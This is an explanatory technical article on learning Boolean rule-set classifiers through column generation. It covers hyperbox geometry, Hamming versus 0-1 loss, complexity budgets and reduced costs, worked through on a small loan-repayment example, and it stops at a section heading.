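# Boolean rule sets by column generation: classifiers built from optimal combinations of hyperboxes

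## Rules, boxes and the optimisation terms needed

A Boolean rule set is a classifier, a model that assigns each case to one of two classes. It consists of a few short rules and predicts the positive class ("yes") if a case satisfies at least one of them, and "no" otherwise. Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, give a small example from lending: the risk is high if the customer has fewer than five accounts, or if the customer has at least seven accounts and a debt above $1,000. A loan officer can read the whole model, question its rules, and check any prediction by hand. People therefore want such models in medicine, criminal justice and business, where a human often makes the final decision.

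Finding a good rule set is hard because even a modest dataset allows more possible rules than any computer could list, and still more possible sets of rules. Dash and colleagues handled this with column generation, a technique from operations research for optimisation problems with too many variables to write down. It starts with a handful of rules, works out which missing rule would help, adds it, and repeats. It can also bound how far the chosen set is from the best possible one on the training data.

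### Conditions, rules and boxes

A *condition* is a yes/no test on one feature, such as "debt is at most 1,000". A *rule* joins one or more conditions with AND, so a case satisfies the rule only when every condition holds. The optimisation papers often call a rule a *clause*. A *rule set* joins rules with OR, and their order doesn't matter. Logicians call this disjunctive normal form, or DNF. *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Rudin and colleagues, 2017) points out that marketing researchers use the same form to describe how shoppers narrow their choices, for example by considering only televisions that are either small and cheap or large and sharp.

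In symbols, suppose every feature is already a yes/no column, with $x_j = 1$ when condition $j$ holds for the case $x$. Let $C_k$ be the conditions in rule $k$, and let $K$ be the chosen set of rules. The prediction is then

$$\hat y(x) = \bigvee_{k \in K} \; \bigwedge_{j \in C_k} x_j .$$

The usual measure of *complexity* is the number of rules plus the total number of conditions in them. The lending example above has two rules and three conditions, so its complexity is 5.

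To see why a rule is a box, treat each case as a point in a space with one axis per numerical feature. The condition "debt at most 1,000" keeps everything on one side of a cut at right angles to the debt axis. Adding "debt above 200" leaves a slice between two parallel cuts, and a condition on income trims that slice along another axis. No condition involves two features at once, so no cut can slant. If $v_j$ is the raw value of feature $j$, the points that survive all the cuts are those with

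$$l_j < v_j \le u_j \quad \text{for every feature } j,$$

where $l_j$ is the largest threshold among the rule's "above" conditions on that feature and $u_j$ is the smallest among its "at most" conditions. In two dimensions this is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, and in many dimensions it is a *hyperbox*, or box for short. A feature that the rule does not mention has no limits, and the box runs the whole length of that axis. So a short rule usually means a large box: each extra condition cuts something away. For a categorical feature, such as type of employment, a subset of the categories takes the place of the interval.

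A rule set predicts "yes" at every point inside at least one box, so its positive region is a union of boxes. The boxes may overlap, lie far apart or form an L. Wang and colleagues picture them as patches meant to cover most of an oval and little else. Enough small boxes can follow any outline, but a slanted or curved edge needs a staircase of them, and each step adds to the rule set's complexity.

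In a small example, a lender has records on fourteen applicants. Each had low or high debt and low or high income, and each either repaid the loan or defaulted. Repaying is the positive class.

```
                     debt low           debt high
                *******************
             +==*=================*====================+
income high  |  *  2 repaid       *   3 repaid         |
             |  *  1 defaulted    *   1 defaulted      |
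             +==*=================*====================+
income low      *  3 repaid       *   0 repaid
                *  0 defaulted    *   4 defaulted
                *******************
```

The starred outline is the box for the rule "debt low". It holds six applicants, five of whom repaid. The double-lined outline is the box for "income high". It holds seven applicants, five of whom repaid. The boxes overlap in the upper left cell, which contains one defaulter. Together they hold all eight applicants who repaid and two of the six who defaulted. The other four defaulters are outside both boxes because they have high debt and low income.

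The rule "debt low AND income low" describes a smaller box, the lower left cell, which contains three applicants who all repaid. With one cut on each axis, there are only eight rules that an applicant could satisfy, four with one condition and four with two, so choosing among them doesn't require a sophisticated search.

### Turning data into yes/no columns

Real data are rarely binary, so the first step is *binarisation*, which converts every feature into yes/no columns. For a categorical feature, Dash and colleagues create one column per category ("employment = self-employed") and another for its negation. For a numerical feature, they compare the value with several thresholds and again add the negation of each comparison. In an example from Wang and colleagues, cutting age at 25, 50 and 75 produces six columns, three for "at least" and three for "below". In their experiments, Dash and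 colleagues use the sample deciles as thresholds. These are the nine values that split the training data into ten groups of equal size, so one numerical feature becomes up to eighteen columns.

Negations are needed because a rule can only require that a column equal 1. Without a column for "age below 50", no rule could put that upper limit on age, and the box would stay open on that side. With negations, two-level rules can represent any Boolean function of the columns, as Su, Wei and colleagues (2015) note in *Interpretable Two-level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification*. Negations can also select subsets of categories. For example, "not a student AND not retired" leaves every other kind of employment. This takes one condition per excluded category, which is clumsy for a feature with forty categories. Wang (2017), in *Multi-Value Rule Sets*, avoided this by letting a single condition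 allow several values.

For numerical features, thresholds suit boxes better than dividing the range into bins and treating the bins as categories. A rule can express any interval between two thresholds with at most two conditions, whereas a rule over bins has to exclude each unwanted bin separately.

All this multiplies the columns, and the number of possible rules grows exponentially with them. Lawless, Dash and colleagues (2023) observe in *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* that $d$ columns allow up to $2^d - 1$ rules, one for each non-empty choice of columns. One of their datasets, from the credit-scoring company FICO, describes the credit histories of 10,459 people with 23 numerical features. Decile thresholds turn these into as many as 414 columns, which makes about $4 \times 10^{124}$ rules. That figure overstates the problem somewhat, because "debt at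 most 1,000 AND debt at most 2,000" is the same box as its first half, and many other combinations contradict themselves. It is fairer to count distinct boxes. Ten slices per feature give 55 possible intervals, so 23 features give $55^{23}$, or about $10^{40}$, boxes, which is still far too many to list.

Another, less obvious drawback of binarisation is that the edges of a box can lie only on thresholds. If the thresholds are deciles and borrowers start to default at a level of debt between two of them, no rule can put its edge there. The "best rule set" is therefore only the best among those whose edges lie on the chosen thresholds.

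The boxes so far enclose the positive class. Sometimes the negative class is easier to box in, and then the natural form is *conjunctive normal form* (CNF), an AND of ORs, which predicts "yes" only when every one of its OR-clauses holds. This needs no separate algorithm. De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (A or B)" into "not A and not B", link the two forms:

$$y = \bigvee_{k} \bigwedge_{j \in C_k} x_j \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \bar y = \bigwedge_{k} \bigvee_{j \in C_k} \bar x_j ,$$

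where a bar means negation. Su and colleagues give the recipe: flip every label and every feature, run the learner for the other form, and put the original features back into the clauses it selects. In the loan data, "debt low OR income high" is a set of two one-condition rules, with complexity 4. The only region it leaves out is the cell with high debt and low income. Read as a CNF formula, the same sentence is a single clause with two conditions, with complexity 3, and all fourteen predictions stay as they were.

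### Lists, trees and weighted ensembles

Of the other models that use if-then rules, the closest to a rule set is the *rule list*, or decision list, a chain of "if … else if … else" in which the first matching line decides. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) shows why a line in such a chain can't be understood on its own. The third line of its medical example assigns diabetes to patients with a body-mass score of at least 0.2 and an age of at least 60. This line applies only to patients who matched neither of the first two, so a reader must add that the patient is not a smoker over 50 with a respiratory illness, and is not at risk of depression. The region it covers is its box minus any parts covered by earlier boxes, and lines further down the list have more boxes to subtract. In a rule set, every rule covers its whole box, whatever other rules are present.

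Wang and colleagues point out that a list is exactly a DNF formula if every line except the default gives the same label, because it then doesn't matter which line a case matches first.

A *decision tree* applies a series of tests that lead from a root to a leaf, which gives the prediction. Each path is a conjunction of conditions, so each leaf is a box. The leaves cannot overlap, and every path begins with the same test. A tree for the loan data could test debt first and then, if debt is high, income. Its positive leaves are "debt low" and "debt high AND income high". The predictions match those of the two overlapping boxes, but the second rule needs the extra condition "debt high" to keep the leaves from overlapping. *Scalable Bayesian rule lists* (Yang, Rudin and Seltzer, 2017) describes a rule list as a one-sided tree, in which each test leads either to a prediction or to the next test.

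According to Lakkaraju and colleagues, sets, lists and trees have equal expressive power. They differ in how much text they need and in how a person has to read them. Dash and colleagues warn that the complexity scores of the different forms are not directly comparable.

*Weighted rule ensembles* give each rule a weight instead of joining the rules with OR. The model adds up the weights of the satisfied rules and compares the total with a cut-off. For example, if "debt low" has a weight of 2, "income high" has a weight of 1 and the cut-off is 2, an applicant with high income and high debt gets a "no" despite satisfying a rule. A Boolean rule set with the same two rules would give this applicant a "yes", because one satisfied rule is enough.

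The decision sets of Lakkaraju and colleagues contain rules for each class, so a case can satisfy rules for different classes, or no rule. They therefore need a tie-breaking function and a default label, and in the experiments one or the other was used for 14% to 22% of cases. A Boolean rule set has rules for the positive class only, so ties cannot arise.

### How earlier learners found their rules

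The standard approach for years was to learn one rule, delete the cases it covers, and learn the next from what remains. *Fast Effective Rule Induction* (Cohen, 1995) introduced RIPPER, the best-known program of this kind. To learn a rule, RIPPER sets aside a third of the remaining cases and uses the other two thirds to add conditions to an empty rule. It adds the condition with the highest information gain (a measure of how well a condition separates the classes) each time, until the rule covers no negative case. It then removes conditions from the end of the rule as long as this helps on the cases set aside. Once the set is complete, it goes back through the rules in order and tries to replace or extend each one. This is quick. A version with two such passes handled half a million artificial cases in 61 minutes of computing time. But RIPPER may miss a pair of conditions that works only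 in combination, because the first condition has to score well alone. It also learns each new rule only from the cases that earlier rules didn't cover. In the full loan data, "income high" covers five applicants who repaid and two who defaulted, but after "debt low" removes its six applicants, only three who repaid and one who defaulted remain. Even the revision pass rebuilds only one rule at a time, so RIPPER never examines most combinations of rules.

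The other approach lists candidate rules first and selects from the list. Lakkaraju and colleagues used a frequent-pattern miner to collect combinations of conditions that hold for at least 1% of cases, then chose among them with a local search that guarantees, in expectation, about two fifths of the best score attainable from those candidates. For Bayesian Rule Sets, Wang and colleagues mined the positive cases for combinations of up to three conditions with a frequency of at least 5%. On one advertising dataset this produced a million rules. They kept the 5,000 with the highest information gain and searched among these by simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse set to escape a dead end. Removing rules that cover too few cases is safe, because Wang and colleagues prove that such rules cannot belong to the best set, given their method's built-in preference for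 small models. They have no such proof for the information-gain filter, which may discard a rule that looks poor alone but covers cases all the others miss. When Dash and colleagues ran the method on fifteen datasets, the cut to 5,000 took effect every time. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, say that an accurate rule list is within reach as long as the mined rules are expressive enough, which frequency alone cannot establish.

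### Linear programs, integer programs and dual values

To choose all the rules together from all possible rules, one must write the choice as an optimisation problem. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) explains that a "model" in this field is that written problem, made up of variables for the decisions, an objective to minimise or maximise, and constraints that any acceptable answer must satisfy. In a *linear program*, the objective and the constraints only multiply variables by fixed numbers and add the results, and the variables may take fractional values. An *integer program* requires some or all of the variables to be whole numbers, very often 0 for "leave out" and 1 for "take".

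Suppose a museum has three corridors that form a triangle. A camera at a corner watches both corridors that meet there, and every corridor needs a camera at one end or the other. With $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ for the number of cameras at each corner, the problem is

$$\min\; c_1 + c_2 + c_3 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_1 + c_2 \ge 1,\;\; c_2 + c_3 \ge 1,\;\; c_1 + c_3 \ge 1 .$$

The minimum is two whole cameras. If fractions are allowed, half a camera at each corner meets every requirement, for a total of 1.5. This version, with the whole-number requirement dropped, is the *linear relaxation*. Half cameras can't be installed, and rounding doesn't help, because rounding up gives three cameras and rounding down gives none. The relaxed answer is still useful because removing a restriction cannot raise the minimum. No real plan can use fewer than 1.5 cameras, and therefore none can use fewer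 than two, so a plan with two cannot be improved.

Along with the solution to a linear program, a solver returns a *dual value* for each constraint, the rate at which the optimum would change if that constraint moved slightly. Here each corridor has a dual value of one half, so if one corridor required 1.1 cameras instead of 1, the total would rise by 0.05, to 1.55. The dual values of the three corridors add up to the full total of 1.5. Where a constraint limits spending, its dual value measures the saving from one more unit of budget, and it is zero if the budget is not fully used. These dual values apply to the relaxation. With whole cameras, raising one corridor's requirement to 1.1 does not increase the total, since two cameras at the ends of that corridor still meet every requirement.

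Integer programs are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. Solvers usually split the problem into two cases by fixing a variable at 0 and then at 1. They solve the relaxation for each case and drop any case whose bound is worse than a solution already found. Vidal and Ferry report that solvers for programs with both integer and continuous variables have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware.

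Some formulations of a problem have more informative relaxations than others. Su and colleagues fixed the number of clauses in advance and gave every feature a separate variable in every clause. The relaxed program tended to have fractional solutions, and the computed errors could be near zero for every case, which reveals little about what a real rule set can achieve. Dash and colleagues assigned one variable to each whole rule. That program is simple to state, but for the FICO data it would have about $10^{40}$ variables even after removing every duplicate box.

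## What the best rule set is best at

Because every possible rule has its own variable, Dash and colleagues can state the whole learning task in four lines, although no computer could write out the sums. Let $P$ be the positive training cases and $N$ the negative ones. $R$ is the collection of all possible rules, and $R_i$ contains the rules that case $i$ satisfies. Rule $k$ has complexity $c_k$, which is one plus its number of conditions. The variable $w_k$ is 1 if the rule goes into the set and 0 if it stays out. The *master problem* is then

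$$
\begin{aligned}
\min\;\; & \sum_{i \in P} \xi_i \;+\; \sum_{i \in N} \sum_{k \in R_i} w_k \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & \xi_i + \sum_{k \in R_i} w_k \ge 1, \quad \xi_i \ge 0 \qquad \text{for every } i \in P, \\
& \sum_{k \in R} c_k w_k \le C, \\
& w_k = 0 \text{ or } 1 \qquad \text{for every } k \in R .
\end{aligned}
$$

If no selected rule covers an applicant who repaid, the sum over $R_i$ is zero and the covering constraint forces $\xi_i$ up to 1. If a selected rule does cover the applicant, the solver sets $\xi_i$ to 0 because it is minimising. The sum of the $\xi_i$ is therefore the number of positive cases that the rule set misses. The double sum counts, for each negative case, the selected rules that cover it. The line with $C$ keeps the total complexity within a budget that the user sets, to keep the model readable and prevent overfitting. The last line means that each rule is either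 selected or not. For the fourteen loan applicants, there are eight selection variables, eight covering constraints (one for each applicant who repaid) and one budget constraint.

The requirement $\xi_i \ge 0$ is easy to overlook, and a conference reviewer of Dash and colleagues pointed out that the printed program omits the limits on $\xi_i$. Without this requirement, a positive case inside two selected boxes could have $\xi_i = -1$, which would reduce the loss by 1 because the case is covered twice. In the loan data, two applicants who repaid are in both the "debt low" and "income high" boxes, so the reported loss would be too low by 2.

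Dash and colleagues note that other linear measures of complexity would work equally well. One could also give missed positives and covered negatives different weights, for example when one class is much rarer, but they did not pursue this.

### Counting errors and counting rules

This program minimises the *Hamming loss*, which Dash and colleagues describe as the number of rules that would have to be selected or removed to classify each misclassified case correctly. A missed positive adds 1 because it needs one more rule. A negative case inside three selected boxes adds 3 because all three rules would have to be removed. The *0-1 loss* is the number of misclassified cases, so either mistake adds 1. The Hamming loss is therefore never below the 0-1 loss, and the two are equal when no negative case lies in more than one selected box.

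The idea comes from Su and colleagues, who wanted a finer measure than right or wrong. If two models misclassify the same case and one needs fewer changes to correct it, an algorithm that improves its model step by step can use that difference. Their version counts changes to individual conditions, so a missed positive adds the number of conditions it fails in the nearest rule, which might be three or four. Dash and colleagues count whole rules, so every missed positive adds exactly 1 and the loss is a plain sum over the selection variables.

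To minimise errors instead, one would give each negative case a variable $\eta_i$ that equals 1 if the case is misclassified, replace the double sum by the sum of the $\eta_i$, and add

$$w_k \le \eta_i \qquad \text{for every } i \in N \text{ and every } k \in R_i .$$

A negative case is misclassified if any selected rule covers it, and it counts as one error no matter how many do. A sum over the rules would count it once for each rule that covers it, so each pair of a negative case and a rule covering it needs its own constraint. In the loan data, every applicant satisfies three of the eight rules, so the six defaulters require 18 constraints. With the 23 FICO features cut at their deciles, every case lies in at least $10^{23}$ different boxes. Column generation is meant for problems with too many variables, but here each new rule would also add constraints, and the current solution has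 no dual values for them.

There is a more compact version with one constraint per negative case:

$$\sum_{k \in R_i} w_k \le M \eta_i ,$$

where $M$ is the largest number of rules the set could contain. It gives the same answer when all variables are whole numbers, but its linear relaxation is weak. With $M = 10$, one fully selected rule over a defaulter forces $\eta_i$ up only to 0.1, so the relaxed program makes this mistake look almost free.

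The 0-1 version is also harder to approximate. Under Hamming loss, each rule adds a fixed penalty, the number of negative cases it covers, regardless of the other rules in the set. If the candidate rules are given and there is no complexity budget, the task becomes weighted set cover, where each positive case must be covered by some rule or left out at a penalty of 1. A simple greedy method always comes within a logarithmic factor of the lowest total penalty. Under 0-1 loss, the penalty a rule adds depends on which negative cases the other rules already cover. Miettinen (2008) studied this form of the problem and proved that it is strongly inapproximable. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result even moderately close to the best.

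### How far apart the two losses can be

Hamming loss is convenient, but the rule set that minimizes it may not make the fewest errors. Lawless and colleagues prove that it can do arbitrarily worse. The following example is similar to one in *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification* (2021), an earlier paper with the same theorem. Suppose that two of $n$ cases are negative, and that each available rule covers one positive case and both negative ones. Selecting a rule removes one missed positive from the Hamming loss but adds 2 for the negatives, a net increase of 1. The empty set therefore has the lowest loss, but it predicts "no" for everyone and gets $n-2$ cases wrong. Selecting all the rules would misclassify only the two negatives. With $n = 100$, that is 98 errors against 2, and the ratio grows without limit as $n$ grows.

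The construction works only because the available rules are so restricted. If every rule were allowed, "age at most 50 OR age above 50" would cover each case exactly once and give a Hamming loss of 2. With all rules available and a large enough budget, the gap disappears, because any union of boxes can be cut into boxes that don't overlap. The two losses are equal for such a set, so the lowest Hamming loss is also the lowest number of errors.

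A tight budget may rule out that kind of cutting, but it also limits the damage. Every rule has a complexity of at least 2, so a set within budget $C$ contains at most $C/2$ rules, and no negative case can add more than $C/2$ to the Hamming loss. Write $E$ for errors and $H$ for Hamming loss, and let $S_H$ and $S_E$ be the sets that minimise each of them within the same budget and from the same candidates. Then

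$$E(S_H) \le H(S_H) \le H(S_E) \le \tfrac{C}{2}\, E(S_E).$$

For a budget of 10, the Hamming choice makes at most five times as many errors as the best set. This bound is weak, but it means that the theorem's extreme cases need budgets that grow with the data. The restriction on candidates resembles what happens on larger datasets, where the method chooses the final set from a pool of generated rules rather than from all possible ones.

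### Overlapping boxes in the loan data

On ordinary data, the difference between the losses more often shows up in the shape of the boxes. For the fourteen applicants, four rule sets are worth comparing:

| Rule set | Complexity | Missed positives | Hamming loss | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no rules | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| debt low | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| debt low OR income high | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| debt low OR (debt high AND income high) | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

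"Debt low" misses the three applicants with high debt who repaid and accepts one defaulter. Adding "income high" accepts those three and one more defaulter, which leaves two errors. But the defaulter with low debt and high income is now in both boxes and counts twice, so the Hamming loss is 3. The last set, whose boxes are the positive leaves of the decision tree for these data, removes the overlap without changing any prediction, and the Hamming loss falls to 2.

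With a budget of 5, the master problem therefore uses an extra condition to separate two boxes, although the shorter set without it gives the same answer for every applicant. Minimising errors would leave the two sets tied. With a budget of 4, the solver finds the shorter set and can prove that no permitted set has a Hamming loss below 3. The shorter set makes only two errors, so this proof doesn't mean that three errors are unavoidable.

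Whether the extra condition is a defect depends on what a reader wants. *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020) argues that an interpretable rule set should ideally have disjoint rules, so that it is clear which rule each case belongs to. In the separated version, every accepted applicant satisfies exactly one rule. But someone who reads "debt high AND income high" by itself might conclude that high debt counts in an applicant's favour, when the debt condition only keeps two boxes from overlapping.

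Minimizing Hamming loss does not reliably produce disjoint rules, because overlap adds to the loss only where the overlap contains negative cases. If the one defaulter with low debt and high income had repaid, the overlapping rule set and the longer one would both have a Hamming loss of 1.

Overlap can also change predictions. Suppose the lender counts each accepted defaulter double, and the budget is 4. The solver rejects "debt low OR income high" because its weighted Hamming loss is 6, against 5 for "debt low" alone, even though its weighted errors are lower, at 4 against 5. This mild case of what the theorem describes occurs even with all eight rules available.

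### What the substitution costs in practice

Su and colleagues solved the linear relaxation of a program that counts errors, and also developed two algorithms for their own Hamming measure, which counts conditions. In their experiments, the two Hamming algorithms generally did better than the other methods for learning rule sets, possibly in part because the relaxed error count tended to give fractional solutions, which they had to convert into yes/no choices.

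Dash and colleagues compared their learner, which minimises Hamming loss, with RIPPER, which doesn't. On *adult*, one of the larger of their fifteen datasets, their learner classified 83.5% of unseen cases correctly and RIPPER 83.6%. Their learner was never more than one percentage point behind RIPPER on any dataset. This suggests that minimising Hamming loss need not reduce accuracy much, but the two programs also search for rules differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss.

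Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2019) made the same substitution in *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, which uses Boolean rules to describe the patients a medical study can draw conclusions about, those who might have received any of the treatments it compares. Their exact formulation counts an unwanted point once if any selected rule covers it. They replaced this with a sum over the rules because it gave better numerical results.

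In *Exact and Efficient Methods for Identifying Carcinogenic Multi-Hit Gene Combinations*, a recent example from cancer research, Willemsen, Ho and Abeywickrama (2026) look for small groups of genes whose joint mutation separates tumour samples from normal ones. Each rule is a conjunction of mutated genes. They maximise the number of tumour samples covered minus the number of times a rule covers a normal sample, which is equivalent to minimising Hamming loss. They describe the count for normal samples as an approximation to the number of false positives, and they solved moderately sized instances to proven optimality.

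### A bound or a penalty

Limiting the model's size with a budget $C$ is also a choice. Su and colleagues had instead added a penalty to the objective, so that the solver minimises the loss plus $\theta$ times the size of the model. Vidal and Ferry note that formulations of sparse regression also differ in whether they limit the number of features or penalise it. Dash and colleagues found a bound more natural, and thought it could give better control where people want an interpretable model. A user can choose a bound before seeing any data. For example, three rules with two conditions each need a budget of 9. With a penalty, $\theta$ sets how much the loss must fall to justify a larger model, and it is hard to say in advance what size of model a given $\theta$ will produce. Because the loss here is a total count, $\theta$ also has to change with the size of the dataset, since twice as many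 cases make twice as many errors.

Some rule sets are also out of reach for a penalty. In the loan data, with $\theta$ as the price of one unit of complexity, the three non-empty sets in the table cost

$$4 + 2\theta, \qquad 3 + 4\theta, \qquad 2 + 5\theta .$$

"Debt low OR income high" has a penalized loss of $3 + 4\theta$. It beats "debt low" only if $\theta$ is below 1/2 and beats the longer set only if $\theta$ is above 1, so no value of $\theta$ selects it. As $\theta$ rises past 2/3, the solution jumps from complexity 5 to complexity 2, and above 2 the solver selects no rules. A complexity budget of 4 selects the intermediate set directly. This difference is partly due to Hamming loss, because under 0-1 loss the same set would have a penalized loss of $2 + 4\theta$ and would win for every positive $\theta$ below 1.

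The effect of a bound depends on how it measures complexity. Willemsen and colleagues limit the number of rules, to ten in their experiments, and separately limit the number of genes in each rule. Such limits don't penalize extra conditions within the permitted length, so with at most two rules for the loan data, the solver would again choose the longer, non-overlapping set.

A bound also has a weakness, because it does not penalize complexity within the budget. If the budget for the loan data were 8, the solver could add "debt low AND income low" to the last set in the table. That rule covers three applicants who repaid, all of them already accepted, and no defaulters. It changes neither the predictions nor the loss, and nothing in the master problem would exclude it. Oberst and colleagues avoid such rules by penalizing each rule by one amount and each condition by another. Dash and colleagues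 mention that one can also use a bound and a penalty together. A very small penalty would then remove the useless rule, and the bound would still limit the model's size.

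## How column generation builds the set

The master problem for real data has too many rules to write out, but almost all of them can be left at zero. The textbook *Optimizing with Column Generation* (2024) restates the theorem that if a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more non-zero variables than constraints. The relaxed master problem has one constraint for each positive case and one for the budget. With 5,000 positive cases, some optimal solution therefore uses at most 5,001 of perhaps $10^{40}$ rules, but it is difficult to know which ones.

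Column generation finds them by alternating between two smaller problems:

1. Solve the *restricted master problem*, which is the linear relaxation with only the rules generated so far.
2. Read off the dual values that the solver returns with the solution.
3. Use them to search all possible rules for one with a negative *reduced cost*, meaning that the loss should fall if the rule came in. This search is the *pricing problem*.
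4. If there is such a rule, add it and return to step 1. If there is none, stop, and choose whole rules from those generated.

Column generation is named after the columns in the solver's table of coefficients. Each row of the table is a constraint and each column is a rule. A rule's column records which positive cases the rule covers and how much of the budget it uses.

Many applications of column generation need artificial variables at the start, because a restricted problem with very few columns may have no solution. Here the variables $\xi_i$ serve this purpose. With no rules, setting every $\xi_i$ to 1 satisfies all the constraints, and the loss is the number of positive cases.

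### What a missing rule would be worth

Suppose the solver has solved the restricted master problem, and let $k$ be a rule that the problem doesn't yet include. Let $P_k$ be the positive cases inside the rule's box and $N_k$ the negative ones. To see whether adding the rule would help, imagine selecting a very small fraction $\varepsilon$ of it and letting the other variables readjust.

The objective counts each selected rule once for every negative case it covers, so the loss rises by $\varepsilon |N_k|$.

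Each positive case in the box now gets $\varepsilon$ of its coverage from the new rule, so the other variables have to supply only $1 - \varepsilon$. This is equivalent to lowering the right-hand side of that case's covering constraint by $\varepsilon$. The constraint's dual value, $\mu_i$, is the rate at which the loss changes with the right-hand side, so the loss falls by $\varepsilon \mu_i$ for each of these cases.

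The rule also uses $\varepsilon c_k$ of the complexity budget. If one more unit of budget would lower the loss by $\lambda$, then losing $\varepsilon c_k$ units raises the loss by $\varepsilon \lambda c_k$.

Adding up the changes and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the reduced cost,

$$r_k = |N_k| - \sum_{i \in P_k} \mu_i + \lambda c_k ,$$

which is the formula that Dash and colleagues use. In words, it is the number of negatives covered, minus the dual values of the positives covered, plus the price of complexity times the rule's complexity.

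The same formula appears when one looks at the problem from the side of the dual values. They solve a linear program of their own:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max\;\; & \sum_{i \in P} \mu_i - C\lambda \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & \sum_{i \in P_k} \mu_i \le |N_k| + \lambda c_k \quad \text{for every rule } k, \\
& 0 \le \mu_i \le 1, \quad \lambda \ge 0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The constraint for rule $k$ requires that the dual values of the positive cases it covers sum to no more than the rule's cost. The restricted problem enforces this only for the rules it contains. A missing rule has a negative reduced cost when the current dual values violate its constraint, and adding the rule enforces the constraint from then on. Once the dual values satisfy every rule's constraint, they are valid for the full master problem, and the restricted solution is also optimal for the full linear relaxation.

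This also explains why the $\mu_i$ act as weights on the positive cases. A case that the current selection misses, even partly, has a weight of 1, because covering it would remove its full contribution to the loss. A case with more coverage than it needs has a weight of 0. For the cases in between, the weight depends on how much the rules that cover them add to the objective. Any rule that the solution uses has a reduced cost of zero, so the weights of its positive cases add up to the rule's coefficient in the objective. Suppose $\lambda$ is zero and a selected box contains fifty positive cases and one negative. The fifty then share a total weight of 1, and a new rule gains almost nothing by covering them again. If the box contained two positives and one negative, the positives would have an average weight of one half, and a rule that covered them without the negative would still be worth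 adding.

### The loan data with a budget of 6

The fourteen loan applicants allow only eight rules, so one can compute each rule's reduced cost by hand. The table gives these values after each solve of the restricted master problem, with a budget of $C = 6$. The selected rules never use up this budget, so $\lambda$ is 0 throughout.

| Rule | Repaid / defaulted | No rules | One rule | Two rules | Three rules |
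|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| debt low | 5 / 1 | **−4** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| income high | 5 / 2 | −3 | −1.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| debt high | 3 / 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| income low | 3 / 4 | 1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4 |
| debt low AND income low | 3 / 0 | −3 | −0.6 | **−0.6** | 0 |
| debt low AND income high | 2 / 1 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| debt high AND income high | 3 / 1 | −2 | **−2** | 0 | 0 |
| debt high AND income low | 0 / 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
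| *Loss* | | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

With no rules, the model rejects every applicant, including the eight who repaid. The loss is 8, and each of the eight has a weight of 1. "Debt low" covers one defaulter and five who repaid, so its reduced cost is $1 - 5 = -4$. "Income high" covers two defaulters and five who repaid, so its reduced cost is $2 - 5 = -3$. The pricing problem returns "debt low".

Adding that rule lowers the loss to 4. Its box contains one defaulter, so the five applicants in it who repaid now have a total weight of 1, or 0.2 each if the weight is split equally. The three repayers with high debt and high income are still outside the box and keep their weight of 1. "Income high" used to have a lower reduced cost than the narrower "debt high AND income high", but two of the five repayers it covers have lost most of their weight, and it still covers both defaulters. Its reduced cost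 is now $2 - (2 \times 0.2 + 3 \times 1) = -1.4$. The narrower rule covers only the three remaining repayers and one defaulter, so its reduced cost is $1 - 3 = -2$ and it is added next.

The loss is then 2, and the weights of those three applicants fall to 1/3 each. "Income high" now has a positive reduced cost. Only "debt low AND income low" still has a negative one, −0.6, because it covers no defaulters and three repayers with a weight of 0.2 each.

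Adding this third rule leaves the loss at 2 but changes the weights to 0 for the three applicants with low debt and low income, 0.5 for the two with low debt and high income, and 1/3 for the three with high debt and high income. At these weights no rule has a negative reduced cost, so the loop stops. The solution selects "debt low" and "debt high AND income high" in full and leaves the third rule at zero. Since it already consists of whole rules, the final choice among the generated rules doesn't change it. The result is the set from the previous section with complexity 5 and non-overlapping boxes.

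### Why the third rule didn't help

A reduced cost of −0.6 should mean that adding the rule lowers the loss. The loss didn't fall because the weights of 0.2 were only one of many valid choices.

After the first round, "debt low" covers each of its five repayers exactly as much as the constraints require. If one of them required 1.1 units of coverage instead of 1, the loss would rise by 0.1, but if that applicant required 0.9, the loss would stay the same because the other four would still need the whole rule. The loss therefore changes at a rate of 1 when the requirement rises and 0 when it falls, so no single rate is correct for both. The linear program fixes only the total weight of the five, which must be 1. The simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, would put all of that weight on one applicant. An interior-point method, which approaches the optimum through the middle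 of the permitted region, would spread it equally.

In the third round, the equal split put some weight on the three applicants with low debt and low income. Covering them with another rule does not improve the objective as long as the two applicants with low debt and high income still need the rule "debt low". If the solver had put the weight on those two instead, no rule would have had a negative reduced cost and the loop would have stopped one round earlier.

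Optimisers call such a solution *degenerate*. Lübbecke (2010), in *Column Generation*, warns that degeneracy makes the dual values less reliable for guiding pricing. Degeneracy can add unproductive rounds, but it can't make the loop stop too early, because the stopping test needs only one valid set of dual values at which every rule has a reduced cost of at least zero.

A tighter budget makes the complexity multiplier $\lambda$ positive. With $C = 4$, "debt low" and "debt high AND income high" no longer fit together, and the relaxed solution contains all of the first and two thirds of the second. One more unit of budget would add the missing third and lower the loss by 2/3, so $\lambda = 2/3$. The total weight of the five repayers in the "debt low" box now has to account for that rule's complexity as well as its defaulter, so it rises from 1 to 7/3. If they share this weight equally, "income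 high" has a reduced cost of −0.6, compared with 0.6 under the larger budget. The best set of whole rules within a budget of 4 needs this short rule.

### Several rules per round, then whole rules

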